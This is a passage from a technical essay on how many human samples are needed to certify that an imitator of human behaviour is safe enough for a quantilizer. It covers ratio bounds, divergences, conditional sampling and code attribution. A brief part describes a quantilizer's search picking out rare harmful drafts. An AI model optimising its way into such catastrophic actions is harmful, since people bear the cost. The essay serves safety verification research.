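An imitator may also be wrong about several actions. *Sparse Uniformity Testing* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2021) considers distributions that differ from uniform on s actions. If s is well below √n, which is 1,000 for the menu, no test can reliably catch all such distributions with far fewer than n·ln n samples, however large the errors. Above √n, detection becomes possible at about n^(3/2)/s samples. For example, if M doubles the probability of 50,000 actions on the menu and omits another 50,000, s is 100,000 and the errors become detectable at around 10^4 samples. With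 errors on this many actions, a tester can add up small discrepancies across them, as a collision count does, instead of looking for one extreme count.

### Checking a known imitator against people

Developers who know M still need human samples to check the bound. Suppose M is uniform over the menu. People may also choose uniformly, or they may never take one unknown action. In the second case, the ratio for that action is infinite, so the tester must reject for every K.

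Adibi and Krysta's calculation also covers this case, with −1 in place of K − 1. The square is still 1, so the tester needs at least 1.3 × 10^7 human samples, however large K is. By contrast, when the tester samples from M and knows that H is uniform, a larger overestimate is easier to find. If K is 2, the tester must also reject when people take an action slightly less than half as often as M predicts, which raises the requirement to about 5 × 10^7.

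The check amounts to seeing nearly every action. If people choose uniformly among the million actions, about 45 actions will not appear in 10^7 samples, and the tester can't tell whether people ever take them. In 2 × 10^7 samples, even one missing action would be unlikely.

The number of samples needed also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Daskalakis and colleagues note that when the known distribution, here M, is uniform over n actions, testing the divergence from people to M takes only on the order of √n samples. This divergence cannot exceed ln n. The divergence from M to people is infinite if people never take one of the n actions, so testing it takes at least on the order of n·ln n samples.

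Gilbert and McMillan studied the general case, in which the tester has a description of both distributions and every outcome has a probability of at least β. They proved a lower bound on the order of 1/(β·α²) samples, where α is the slack allowed in the logarithm of the ratio, and gave a test that uses ln(n)/(α²·β²). For a uniform menu with α = ln 2, these are about 2 × 10^6 and 3 × 10^13 samples. The second figure is so large because their proof greatly overestimates the noise in the counts of rare actions. A standard Chernoff bound on the counts reduces β² to β, so the two bounds then differ only by a logarithmic factor.

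Developers could impose a floor by removing from M every action with a probability below β and rescaling the rest. At most 1/β actions would remain, however large n was, and the check would take on the order of ln(1/β)/β human samples, or about 9 × 10^4 for β = 10^-4. But if the removed actions together had half of M's probability, rescaling would double every remaining ratio.

How well a probability floor works depends on how concentrated M is. If M is uniform over a million options, any floor above 10^-6 removes all of them. If the options are 20-word replies, a floor of 10^-4 might leave only a few stock phrases.

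### Weaker conditions

A ratio bound is the same as a limit of ln K on the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and lower orders give weaker guarantees. If the Rényi divergence of order α from M to H is D, with α above 1, any event E satisfies

M(E) ≤ (e^D · H(E))^(1 − 1/α)

When H is uniform, estimating the divergence is equivalent to estimating the Rényi entropy of M. Adibi and Krysta found that this takes on the order of α·n^(1 − 1/α) samples for integer orders α up to about ln n. The table assumes a divergence of ln 2 and a catastrophic action that people take one time in a million. The last column gives the largest chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes that action.

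| Order α | Samples for the menu | Limit on M(E) | Quantilizer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^3 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^4 | 1.6 × 10^-4 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^5 | 2.8 × 10^-5 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10^6 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 0.0007 |
| Infinite (K = 2) | 1.4 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^-6 | 0.0002 |

Noninteger orders can require more samples. According to *Optimal Rényi and Logarithmic Additive Functional Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026), the number of samples needed at a fixed noninteger order grows as n/ln n. For order 1.5, that scaling gives about 7 × 10^4 samples, far more than for order 2, even though a bound at order 2 is stricter.

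These sample requirements assume that H is uniform. In general, every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite if M ever takes an action that people never take, so the argument about rare actions applies again.

Another option is to limit how often M breaks the ratio bound. Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile of a model as the probability that a human response is at least N times as likely under H as under M. Best-of-N sampling needs this probability to be small, because N drafts would otherwise often miss the responses that people give. A quantilizer instead needs M to rarely take actions that are at least N times as likely under M as under H.

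Chen and colleagues also prove that the coverage profile is at most the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e). With H and M exchanged, this means that if the KL divergence from M to H is 0.01, up to 0.17% of the actions M takes can be ones it makes 1,000 times too likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take such actions 17% of the time. The KL limit would have to be much smaller to be useful, and samples can't certify such a limit in general.

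A more useful condition allows the ratio bound to fail by a small total amount δ:

Σ max(M(a) − K·H(a), 0) ≤ δ

Information theorists call the left-hand side the hockey-stick divergence. The condition is equivalent to M(E) ≤ K·H(E) + δ for every event E. If costs lie between 0 and 1, it guarantees that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (K · human cost + δ)/q

This guarantee reduces to the one for total variation distance when K = 1 and to the one for a pure ratio bound when δ = 0. The δ term covers errors too rare to appear in the data. For example, if M assigns probability 10^-10 to a catastrophic action that people never take, no finite K satisfies the pure ratio bound, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes that action with probability at most 10^-8.

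This condition is testable because small changes in the distributions have small effects on it. Gilbert and McMillan show that moving a probability of α within each distribution raises the required δ by at most (1 + K)·α. If the tester has only samples from both distributions and must accept any M that meets the condition at a given δ > 0, it still needs nearly n samples. Gilbert and McMillan's own test is no better than learning H. For a fixed K, it uses on the order of n/α² samples, where α is now the gap between the δ it accepts and the δ it rejects.

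If M is known and the tester need only accept a perfect imitator, the test is much cheaper. Since the hockey-stick divergence never exceeds the total variation distance, an ordinary identity test with √n/δ² samples is enough. The Hellinger test of Daskalakis and colleagues does better when K is above 1, because every action satisfies

(√M(a) − √H(a))² ≥ (1 − 1/K)·(M(a) − K·H(a))

The left side minus the right is (√(M(a)/K) − √(K·H(a)))², which is never negative. Summing over the actions that break the ratio bound shows that if the hockey-stick divergence is at least δ, the squared Hellinger distance is at least (1 − 1/K)·δ/2. The Hellinger test takes on the order of √n divided by the squared distance, so it needs about

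2√n/((1 − 1/K)·δ)

human samples. With K = 2 and δ = 10^-6, that is 4 × 10^9 for the menu, compared with 10^15 for a total variation distance of 10^-6. If people cause a catastrophe one time in a billion, a pass limits the quantilizer's risk at q = 0.01 to about 10^-4. The saving on catastrophes that people never cause thus extends to any that M makes much too likely. For the replies, the same test needs 4 × 10^46 samples. As before, only a very accurate imitator is sure to pass: a model that tallies choices from the menu would need about 4 × 10^12 records.

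Learning an imitator that meets a relaxed ratio bound can take far less data, at least in one direction. Ueno and Wolfer (2026), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Hockey-stick Divergence*, proved that with m records the expected hockey-stick divergence from H to the learned distribution can be as low as

exp(−m(K − 1)²/(2K·n))

For K = 2 and an expected divergence of 10^-6, about 5.5 × 10^7 records from the menu are enough, while learning H to within a total variation distance of 10^-6 would take 10^18. But this bound limits how far the imitator underestimates the probabilities of people's actions, and a quantilizer needs a limit on how far it overestimates them. Ueno and Wolfer's method adds a little probability to every action, so with K = 2 the imitator chooses uniformly from the whole menu, including catastrophic actions, a third of the time. A quantilizer instead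 needs an imitator that leaves out actions that appear only a few times in the records.

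## How far worst-case bounds apply to human behavior

The figures for the 20-word replies count all 10^80 strings, including gibberish, so they are arguably too high for real human behavior. A test needs fewer samples when behavior concentrates on fewer actions, and a formula gives the number when M is known.

### The cost of testing a particular imitator

The bound of √n/ε² is what the hardest M requires. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, worked out the cost for each M separately. Apart from constant factors and two adjustments, it is ‖M‖/ε² human samples, where ‖M‖ is the 2/3-norm:

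‖M‖ = (Σ M(a)^(2/3))^(3/2)

If M is uniform, each of the n terms is n^(−2/3), so the sum is n^(1/3) and the norm is √n. Any other M over n actions has a smaller norm. The square of the norm is an effective domain size, the number of equally likely actions that would be as hard to test. For the menu of a million actions at ε = 0.1:

| Shape of M | 2/3-norm | Effective domain size | Human samples |
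|---|---|---|---|
| All actions equally likely | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^5 |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank | 360 | 1.3 × 10^5 | 3.6 × 10^4 |
| Each action half as likely as the one before | 2.2 | 5 | 220 |

In the last case, the test would still take about 220 samples even if there were infinitely many possible actions. But this saving requires the probabilities to fall very steeply. The middle row follows Zipf's law, a common assumption about word frequencies. Its most popular action is a million times as likely as its least popular, yet this reduces the number of samples by less than a factor of three.

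Two adjustments can further reduce the number of samples needed. The tester can ignore M's most likely action. Probabilities sum to 1, so at least half of any mismatch must lie in the other actions. The tester can also group the least likely actions, as long as their total probability under M is a small fraction of ε. A large mismatch among these actions would mean that people take them much more often than M does, so the tester only needs to count how many human samples fall in the group.

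This second adjustment matters a lot for language models, which normally give every string some probability. Suppose M spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over the 10^80 strings. This part alone has a norm of 0.001 × 10^40 = 10^37. At ε = 0.1, the tester can lump these strings together, so the large norm doesn't increase the number of samples needed. A quantilizer might need ε = 10^-6, though. At that ε, 0.1% is too much probability to lump together, and the test takes on the order of 10^49 human replies.

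The test itself modifies Pearson's chi-squared test, which dates from 1900. If X(a) is the number of times action a appears among m human samples, the new test adds up

[(X(a) − m·M(a))² − X(a)] / M(a)^(2/3)

whereas Pearson's adds up (X(a) − m·M(a))²/M(a). Suppose M gives two actions a probability of 1/4 each and divides the rest evenly among 500,000 others, but people take the two common actions with probabilities 1/8 and 3/8. Anyone who looked at those two actions would notice within a few dozen samples. Yet even with 10,000 samples, the change moves Pearson's statistic by less than a third of its standard deviation, because dividing by M(a) magnifies the noise from the rare actions. It moves the new statistic by dozens of standard deviations.

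### How many replies people choose among

Nobody can compute the 2/3-norm of the distribution of human replies, but the entropy of text gives a rough estimate of the effective domain size. If a reply has b bits of entropy, people choose among roughly 2^b typical replies.

Language models provide estimates of b. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's predictions on 925 stories people had posted on Reddit and reports an average surprise of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. A 20-word reply has about 27 tokens, at roughly four tokens per three words, so it carries about 100 bits.

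Messages to chatbots are perhaps closer to the replies in the example. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the human side of conversations with chatbots. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, was 5.60 on WildChat and 14.92 on PRISM, two collections of real messages.

| Human text | Bits per token | Typical 27-token replies | Human samples at ε = 0.1 |
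|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat messages | 2.5 | 2 × 10^20 | 10^12 |
| Reddit stories | 3.7 | 10^30 | 10^17 |
| PRISM messages | 3.9 | 5 × 10^31 | 7 × 10^17 |

So the objection is largely right about the size of the numbers. The general bound required 10^42 replies, which is 10^25 times more than 10^17. A billion people writing one reply per second would produce 10^17 replies in about three years. The WildChat figure would fit within the stock of public text if all of that text were replies to the same message. But no message has ever received a trillion replies, and each new situation needs its own set of replies.

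These estimates could be too high or too low. A model's average surprisal is an upper bound on the true entropy, so a better model might give a lower count of typical replies. But the 2/3-norm gives rare replies more weight than entropy does, which raises the number of samples needed. The square of the norm is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order 2/3, which is never below the ordinary entropy. The number of samples also depends on the situation. Most people asked for the capital of France will give one of a few answers, so a few hundred samples might be enough to test an imitator on that question.

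Developers who know M can calculate a firmer minimum from the probability of its most likely reply. *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* (Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues, 2018) shows that if no outcome has a probability above p, a test needs at least on the order of 1/(√p·ε²) samples. If the imitator's most likely reply has a probability of 10^-12, the test needs at least on the order of 10^8 human replies at ε = 0.1. The paper uses the bound to prove that nobody could feasibly certify certain quantum computers from their outputs alone, even with a complete description of the correct distribution and unlimited computing power. Certification was infeasible because the distribution was so flat, regardless of how hard it was to compute.

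An outside auditor who can't see M's probabilities doesn't know which replies are typical, and so needs more samples. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Uniformity Testing* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) studies how to test whether a distribution is uniform over some unknown set of outcomes. If the set has n members, the test takes as many samples as closeness testing on n outcomes, up to a constant factor. Strings outside the set, such as gibberish, don't count towards n, so they don't add to the samples needed. But for 10^30 typical replies the test takes about 2 × 10^21 samples, 20,000 times the figure for a known set. A tolerant test would take about 10^30 samples even if the set were known.

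### Tracing a mismatch to a few words

Another way to reduce the number of samples needed is to assume that each part of a reply depends directly on only a few other parts. In a Bayesian network, every variable has at most d "parents", and once their values are known, the other earlier variables make no difference. A 20-word reply would fit this model if, for example, people chose each word based only on the previous d words.

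If H and M are both networks of this kind with the same parents, the squared Hellinger distance between them is at most the sum of the squared distances over 20 groups, each made up of one word and its parents. If the total variation distance is at least ε, the squared Hellinger distance is at least ε²/2, so at least one group must have a squared distance of at least ε²/40. For ε = 0.1, that is 2.5 × 10^-4. The tester can therefore check each group separately instead of comparing whole replies.

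If each word depends only on the one before, a group has 10^8 possible values. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Hellinger test then needs about 4 × 10^7 human replies, which is 10^4 (the square root of 10^8) divided by the squared distance. If each word depends on two earlier words, the test needs about 4 × 10^9 replies, and each additional earlier word multiplies that number by 100.

Daskalakis and colleagues call this localization of distance and credit it to Daskalakis and Pan. It also works with total variation distance, but then it guarantees a difference only on the order of ε/20 in one group. Detecting that difference takes about ten times as many replies, and the disadvantage grows with reply length.

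In an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, a mismatch can be traced to a single pair of variables. Each variable is +1 or −1, and the probability of an outcome x is proportional to exp(Σ θᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ), where θᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between variables i and j. If H and M both have this form, the KL divergences in the two directions add up to

Σ (θᵢⱼ under H − θᵢⱼ under M) · (average of xᵢ·xⱼ under H − average under M)

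With 100 variables, there are 2^100 possible outcomes, about as many as there are typical 20-word replies. If the total variation distance is 0.1, this sum is at least 0.04. There are 4,950 pairs, so if every link strength lies between −1 and 1, the average product for at least one pair must differ by at least 4 × 10^-6. Estimating all the averages that precisely takes about 5 × 10^11 samples. Doubling the number of variables multiplies this number by a little over 16, but multiplies the general bound by 10^15.

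Until recently, nobody had a comparable test for two Bayesian networks seen only through samples, unless the tester could assume that they had the same parents. Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Equivalence Testing*, gave the first one that improves on learning both networks. For 100 yes-or-no variables at ε = 0.1, with logarithmic factors left out, the costs are:

| Task | d = 3 | d = 20 |
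|---|---|---|
| M known, same parents | 3 × 10^4 | 10^7 |
| Both sampled, same parents | 5 × 10^4 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Both sampled, parents may differ | 10^8 | 4 × 10^8 |
| Learning both networks | 8 × 10^4 | 10^10 |

The method uses a simpler test, which must accept two identical distributions and reject two whose entropies differ by at least δ. For n outcomes, this takes on the order of min(n^(3/4)/δ, n^(2/3)/δ^(4/3)) + 1/δ² samples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Passing this test alone would be weak evidence that an imitator matches human behavior, because two distributions can have equal entropies and no actions in common. But a network's entropy is a sum of terms that each involve one variable and its parents. If H and M have nearly equal entropies on every group of d + 1 variables, then a choice of parents that fits one network also nearly fits the other, and the tester can then compare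 the groups directly. The entropies must agree to within about ε²/100, or 10^-4, so the 1/δ² term gives the 10^8 in the table.

With three parents, the new test needs over a thousand times as many samples as learning does, but it is faster because the running time of the known learning method grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 parents, the test needs fewer samples than learning, but checking every group of 21 variables would take more than 10^50 steps.

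### Whether the structure is real

All these savings require H and M to have the assumed structure, and human text probably doesn't have it. If each character depended directly only on the last R characters, showing a model more than R of them would not help it predict the next one. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters of context in many kinds of text. A 20-word reply has little more than 100 characters, so there is no good reason to assume that its last word doesn't depend directly on its first.

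Hidden causes also make distant words depend on one another. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes human replies as a mixture over writers' unrecorded states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. An angry writer may be curt in both the first sentence and the last. Even if words depended only on nearby words once we knew the writer's mood, distant words would still depend on one another in records that omit the mood.

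In general, developers can't check the structure with the same samples. If 100 yes-or-no variables are independent fair coin flips, they form a Bayesian network with no parents, so a test for structure must accept their distribution. Paninski's construction can alter this distribution by dividing the 2^100 outcomes into pairs and making a randomly chosen member of each pair slightly more likely than the other. For any fixed distribution, the average distance to these random alternatives is at least ε. There are so many random choices, one for each pair, that the distance hardly varies, and there are comparatively few networks with a small d. Nearly all of the alternatives are therefore almost ε away from every such network, and a test for structure must reject them.

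But Paninski's bound implies that no test can tell these alternatives from the uniform distribution with fewer than 0.15·√n/ε² samples, which is 1.7 × 10^16 here. Confirming the structure therefore takes about as many samples as testing M without assuming it. The assumption has to be justified some other way, such as by knowledge of how people produce the behavior. That might be possible for a form with separate questions, where someone can argue that one answer doesn't influence another, but it would be hard for conversation.

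### Whether trained imitators resemble the hard cases

Because imitators aren't trained to defeat a test, they may be easier to check than the distributions constructed to prove the lower bounds.

The hard cases are less contrived than this suggests. Paninski's alternatives are generated by coin flips, and a test with too few samples fails on average across them, not only on the worst one. In Valiant and Valiant's *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning*, the hardest mismatch to detect for any known M is also a small random error in every probability. A model that tallies records, like the one that learned from 100 million choices on the menu, makes similar errors by chance alone.

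Neural networks make different errors because they generalize from one reply to similar ones. A model that is too polite will be too polite in thousands of replies, so a tester who thinks to measure politeness can find the error with few samples. Current imitators show such errors. Kang and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The assistants assigned much lower probability to human messages than to their own, whereas a perfect imitator would on average assign both the same probability. The original models came close, although matching averages don't prove that the distributions match. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the best simulator of chatbot users scored 80 out of 100 for agreement with people's behavior, measured on 880 messages from 128 people. Even a perfect imitator might score below 100 because people vary, but a few hundred messages were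 enough to separate the better simulators from the worse.

An imitator may still be unsafe once these visible errors are gone. Training by prediction barely penalizes a model for giving a little probability to something that people never do. The original models, for example, still produced occasional replies that didn't belong in the conversation. Kang and colleagues addressed this by having an assistant model choose among several drafts, which gave the best overall results. This helps if the assistant recognizes the bad drafts. A quantilizer selects by utility instead, so its own search may pick out the bad drafts even without an adversary.

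Errors are also likely to be larger in situations that the training data seldom covers. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat, had more than twice the perplexity on PRISM. Unfamiliarity seems to account for most of this gap, rather than PRISM messages being harder to predict, because the model they started from had a perplexity of 98 on WildChat and 90 on PRISM.

Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar and that the imitator behaves disastrously whenever it arises. The total variation distance averaged over all situations could be as low as 10^-4, so an ordinary test at ε = 0.1 would not be required to reject the imitator. Testing that situation separately would expose the problem, but someone would first have to think of it, and 100,000 human records would contain only about ten examples.

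## What conditional samples and known probabilities change

The lower bounds so far apply to testers who can only watch, and who therefore rarely learn anything about actions people rarely take. A tester who could run experiments might do better. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) studies testers who can name any set S of actions and receive a draw from the distribution restricted to S. In such a conditional sample, each action a in S has probability H(a)/H(S), where H(S) is the total probability of S. For example, if S consists of granting the refund and refusing it, the human clerks grant it with probability 0.50/0.70, or about 71%.

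### Comparing two actions

If the tester restricts H to two actions x and y, the answer is y with probability H(y)/(H(x) + H(y)). This probability depends only on the ratio of H(x) to H(y), so the answers are equally informative whether each action has a probability of 10^-80 or one in a million.

Conditional samples from pairs of actions are enough to detect the distributions that Paninski used to prove the lower bound for uniformity testing. With ε = 0.1, half of the actions have probability 1.2/n and the other half 0.8/n. Two actions picked at random have an even chance of having different probabilities, and if they do, the more likely one comes up in 60% of the pair's conditional samples. Suppose the tester picks five random pairs, takes 400 conditional samples from each, and rejects if either action in any pair comes up at least 225 times. The tester will wrongly reject a uniform H about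 7% of the time and miss one of Paninski's distributions about 4% of the time. This test takes 2,000 samples for both the menu and the 20-word replies. For the replies, a tester who only watches needs on the order of 10^42.

If neither action is more than R times as likely as the other, on the order of R·ln(1/δ)/η² conditional samples are enough to estimate the ratio of their probabilities to within a factor of 1 ± η, with error probability δ. The number of samples grows with R because the less likely action has to come up several times.

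To test any H for uniformity, the tester also has to find two actions whose probabilities differ noticeably. If H is ε away from uniform, noticeably overused actions make up on the order of ε of people's behavior, and noticeably underused ones make up on the order of ε of the menu. The tester can draw about 1/ε actions from H, pick about 1/ε more from the menu at random, and compare each action in one group with each in the other. This takes about 1/ε² comparisons, each using about 1/ε² samples. Canonne and colleagues reduce the total to about 1/ε² samples and prove that no test can use far fewer, even if it conditions on sets of more than two actions.

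### Choosing larger sets

Pairs work less well when M is far from uniform. If one action is a billion times as likely as another under M, the rarer one will almost never come up. The tester can instead compare an action with a set of rarer ones that together have about the same probability under M. If the sets can be any size, identity testing takes about 1/ε² samples, however large n is. Narayanan (2020) proved in *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* that it takes about √(log n)/ε² with pairs alone. Narayanan also gave a tolerant test that uses sets of any size and takes about 1/ε⁴ samples. At ε = 0.1, that is about 10^4 samples for either example, whereas a tolerant tester who only watches needs on the order of 5 × 10^79 for the replies.

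When both distributions are available only through samples, the domain size matters again, but only slightly. Suppose H and M use the same small, unknown part of the menu of actions, but with slightly different probabilities. A set that contains only one of these actions gives the same answer under H and M, while the answers from a set with very many of them vary too much to reveal the small differences. The tester needs a set with just a few, but can't tell how large that set should be without knowing how many actions are in use. For the replies, there are about 266 sizes to consider, each double the one before. A tester who sees each answer before choosing the next set can keep halving this range and find a suitable size in about eight steps. This is roughly why adaptive closeness testing depends on log log n.

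A tester who must fix every set in advance can't search this way and has to draw about 1/ε² samples for each size. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, October 2026) proves that such a tester needs log n/ε² samples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. The best earlier test used (log n)^12/ε² samples, or about 4 × 10^17 for the menu at ε = 0.1, far more than the 10^8 for learning H. Kamath developed the new algorithm and its analysis with an AI model.

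A non-adaptive test fixes all the sets it will condition on before it sees any samples. For identity testing, Kamath points out that choosing new sets just once, after seeing the first samples, removes the dependence on n. For closeness testing at ε = 0.1, fixing the sets in advance may be better. The best bound for adaptive tests includes a term of 1/ε⁵, or 10^5 samples, while for fixed sets log n/ε² is 2,000 for the menu and 27,000 for the replies.

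Certifying a ratio bound still takes many samples, even when they are conditional. In the earlier example, M is uniform over n actions, and people either match it or never take one unknown action. A set of s actions contains the missing action with probability s/n, and if it does, the distributions of the answer in the two cases are 1/s apart. Each conditional sample therefore adds at most 1/n, on average, to the distance between the two cases, whatever the size of the set. A valid tester needs a distance of at least 1/3, so it needs at least n/3 samples. That is about 330,000 for the menu and 3 × 10^79 for the replies.

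Estimating the absolute probability of a rare action can also still take many samples. Canonne and colleagues give the example of a distribution in which one action has probability 1 − φ and all the others share the remaining φ. The tester can easily compare the rare actions with one another, but needs on the order of 1/φ samples to learn how rare they are, or about a billion if φ is one in a billion.

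### Intervals, coordinates and prefixes

In *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024) call unrestricted conditioning "very powerful but not realistic", because anyone who could restrict a distribution to any set would probably already have a full description of it. Researchers therefore also study testers that can condition only on certain sets.

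If the outcomes have an order, as prices do, the tester might sample only from intervals between a lower and an upper limit. Closeness testing with such intervals takes about log n/ε² samples. If each outcome is a list of values, such as the answers on a form, the tester might fix some of the values and leave the rest open, which is called subcube conditioning. According to *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025), identity testing for strings of L symbols takes about L² subcube samples at a fixed ε.

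A prefix query fixes only the first few symbols of a string and samples a continuation. Adar and colleagues use these queries in a test based on the fact that if two distributions over strings differ, their next-symbol probabilities must differ after some shared beginnings. The tester generates part of a string from the imitator, stops at a random point, and repeatedly samples the next symbol from both the imitator and the human.

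The mismatch might be large after a few beginnings or small after nearly all of them. The tester covers both possibilities by trying many beginnings with a few continuations each, then fewer beginnings with more continuations each, and so on. For strings of L bits, this takes about L/ε² queries in total.

Fourteen bits can encode any word from the 10,000-word vocabulary, so a 20-word reply is a string of 280 bits. This gives an estimate of about 28,000 queries for the test, but the actual number would be much larger because one step of the proof alone adds a factor of about 300.

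The table sets constants to one, leaves out smaller logarithmic factors, and uses binary logarithms, with ε = 0.1.

| Sets the tester can choose | Task | Samples | Menu | 20-word replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | M known | √n/ε² | 10^5 | 10^42 |
| Pairs | M known | √(log n)/ε² | 450 | 1,600 |
| Any, adaptively | M known | 1/ε² | 100 | 100 |
| None | Both sampled | the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε² | 2 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^54 |
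| Any, fixed in advance | Both sampled | log n/ε² | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| Intervals | Both sampled | log n/ε² | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| Prefixes, in bits | Both sampled | L/ε² | 2,000 | 28,000 |

To work in bits, the tester must be able to limit the next word to part of the vocabulary, because that is how the first few bits of a word are fixed. A tester who can only ask for the next word needs a number of queries that depends on how many words might come next. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) show in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that if at most k words can follow any beginning, estimating the distance to within ε takes at most about L²k/ε² queries and at least about Lk/(ε² log k). If all 10,000 words are possible, that is between 1.5 million and 400 million queries for the replies.

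### What a language model can provide

Language models support all these queries about their own output distributions. They generate text one token at a time, so they can continue any prefix, and many also provide the probability of every possible next token. But querying M gives information only about M, so it can't reduce the number of human samples below what identity testing needs.

Testing would be easy if people reported probabilities as well. The total variation distance is the average, over actions drawn from H, of

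max(0, 1 − M(a)/H(a))

In the refund example, this quantity is 0.2 when a clerk grants the refund and 0 otherwise. Clerks grant half the refunds, so the average is 0.10, as before. The quantity always lies between 0 and 1, so about 1/ε² draws are enough to estimate its average, whatever n is.

Two language models can be compared in this way. Computing the probability of a reply takes one query per word, so Price and colleagues need on the order of L/ε² queries for replies of L words, or 2,000 for 20-word replies. They used their methods to measure the distance between two programs that serve the same small model. A server can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, for instance because it processes each one alongside different requests. If these errors are independent and have relative size σ, the number of queries rises to about (L + L²σ²)/ε².

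Such a comparison could reduce the human data needed when developers replace an imitator they have already tested. If the old version is within 0.05 of H and the new one is within 0.01 of the old, the new one is within 0.06 of H. This reasoning doesn't work for ratio bounds. Price and colleagues note that the KL divergence can become infinite just because one version samples from the 20 most likely tokens and another from the 30 most likely.

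Access to a sampler's source code allows other kinds of queries. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers Using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that turn a random number between 0 and 1 into an outcome. Someone who controls the random number can confine the outcome to an interval. The paper's tester ran up to 1,000 times faster than the previous best because it takes advantage of smooth distributions.

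Even with the source code, testing can be impractical. The quantum uniformity test by Canonne and colleagues runs the code on the order of n^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) times, which is about 2,000 runs for the menu but 10^28 for the replies. Computing every output probability would give perfect information, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the program.

### What people can provide

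Canonne and colleagues suggested that pair queries might suit a human expert who can judge which of two outcomes is more likely. But the theorems require samples from H, and the expert would be giving an opinion about H instead.

Offering people a choice between two options produces samples, but they may come from the wrong distribution. Suppose commuters drive half the time and otherwise take one of two equally good buses, each a quarter of the time. Of the trips by car or by the first bus, two thirds are by car. But if the second bus stops running, its passengers will switch to the first, and only half of all trips will be by car. A tester who removed the second bus to create a conditional sample would therefore reject a perfect model of the commuters.

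Rare actions are even harder to elicit. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong drug one time in a million and a tenfold overdose one time in two million. A conditional sample from these two errors would be the wrong drug two thirds of the time. Telling the nurse to make one of the two errors would not produce that sample, because the nurse would refuse or pick whichever seemed less harmful.

In theory, a conditional sample counts as one sample however unlikely the set is, but in practice the tester would have to wait for someone to choose an action in the set. If the set is two actions from a uniform menu of a million, only one record in 500,000 falls in it. Collecting the 2,000 conditional samples that detected Paninski's distributions would then take a billion ordinary records, 10,000 times as many as the usual test uses.

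Canonne and colleagues compare conditional sampling to stratified polling, in which pollsters sample each group of people separately. Pollsters can do this because they can find out someone's age or address before the interview, but they can't select people by an action that hasn't happened yet.

Asking people to continue a prefix is more natural, since anyone can read the first eight words of a reply and write a ninth. But the theory requires a draw from the people who would have written those eight words, and the reader may not be one of them. Suppose half of all writers are angry. Angry writers begin with "No" 90% of the time and always end curtly, while calm writers begin with "No" 10% of the time and never end curtly. Of the real replies that begin with "No", 90% end curtly. If random people continue from "No" in their own mood, only 50% will end curtly. A perfect imitator of whole replies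 would fail a test against these continuations, because 90% of its replies that begin with "No" would end curtly.

A writer interrupted partway through a reply could continue it faithfully, but only once, and most openings longer than a few words never occur again.

Developers could instead imitate a chain of people, with a new person writing each word after reading the words so far. Human continuations would then be exactly the samples the theory requires. Testing 20-word replies might take millions of answers, which a large company could collect. But the safety argument would depend on how chains of strangers behave when they write one word each, and nobody has much experience of that.

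Consulting someone who claimed to know H wouldn't remove the need for human data either. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) describes protocols for checking such claims when the person making them might be lying. To verify a claim about a distribution's entropy or its distance from uniform, the known protocols use about √n samples, which is about 1,000 for the menu and 10^40 for the replies.

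Developers can query M in almost any way, but ordinary records give them only plain samples from H, so their problem is again identity testing.

### Attributing code to a language model

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) tries a test with this kind of access on real models. The tool, Anubis, takes a batch of code samples from an unknown source and decides whether a particular language model wrote most of them. It can generate its own samples from the suspect model and estimate the probability that the model would write any given sample. The unknown source corresponds to people in the imitation problem, and the suspect model to the imitator.

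Anubis draws as many samples from the suspect as the batch contains, then sorts both sets into buckets by the suspect's probabilities, with each bucket covering a factor of two. If the two sets fill the buckets in different proportions, Anubis rejects. Otherwise it checks within each bucket whether the same samples turn up in both sets, using almost the same statistic as Chan and colleagues' closeness test.

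Different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. GPT-2, for example, can write "a!=b" in at least two ways. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. Anubis adds up only some of them, so its estimate is a lower bound.

The experiment used 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Three small models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, each wrote 2,000 solutions to every problem. Canonne and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma as the suspect models and mixed their solutions with Stable-Code's in various proportions.

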